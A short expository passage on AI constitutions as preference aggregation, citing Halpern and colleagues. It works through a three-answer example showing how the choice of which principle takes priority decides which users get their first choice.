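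The objection is that someone has to set the principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that a constitution for an AI system is itself made by combining people's preferences about principles, and that applying it still takes discretion when principles conflict. One principle might require the policy to give most users what they prefer, and another might require it to avoid answers that many users like least. In the example with three answers, the policy would give A under the first principle and B under the second, so whoever decides which principle takes priority also decides which users get their first choice.
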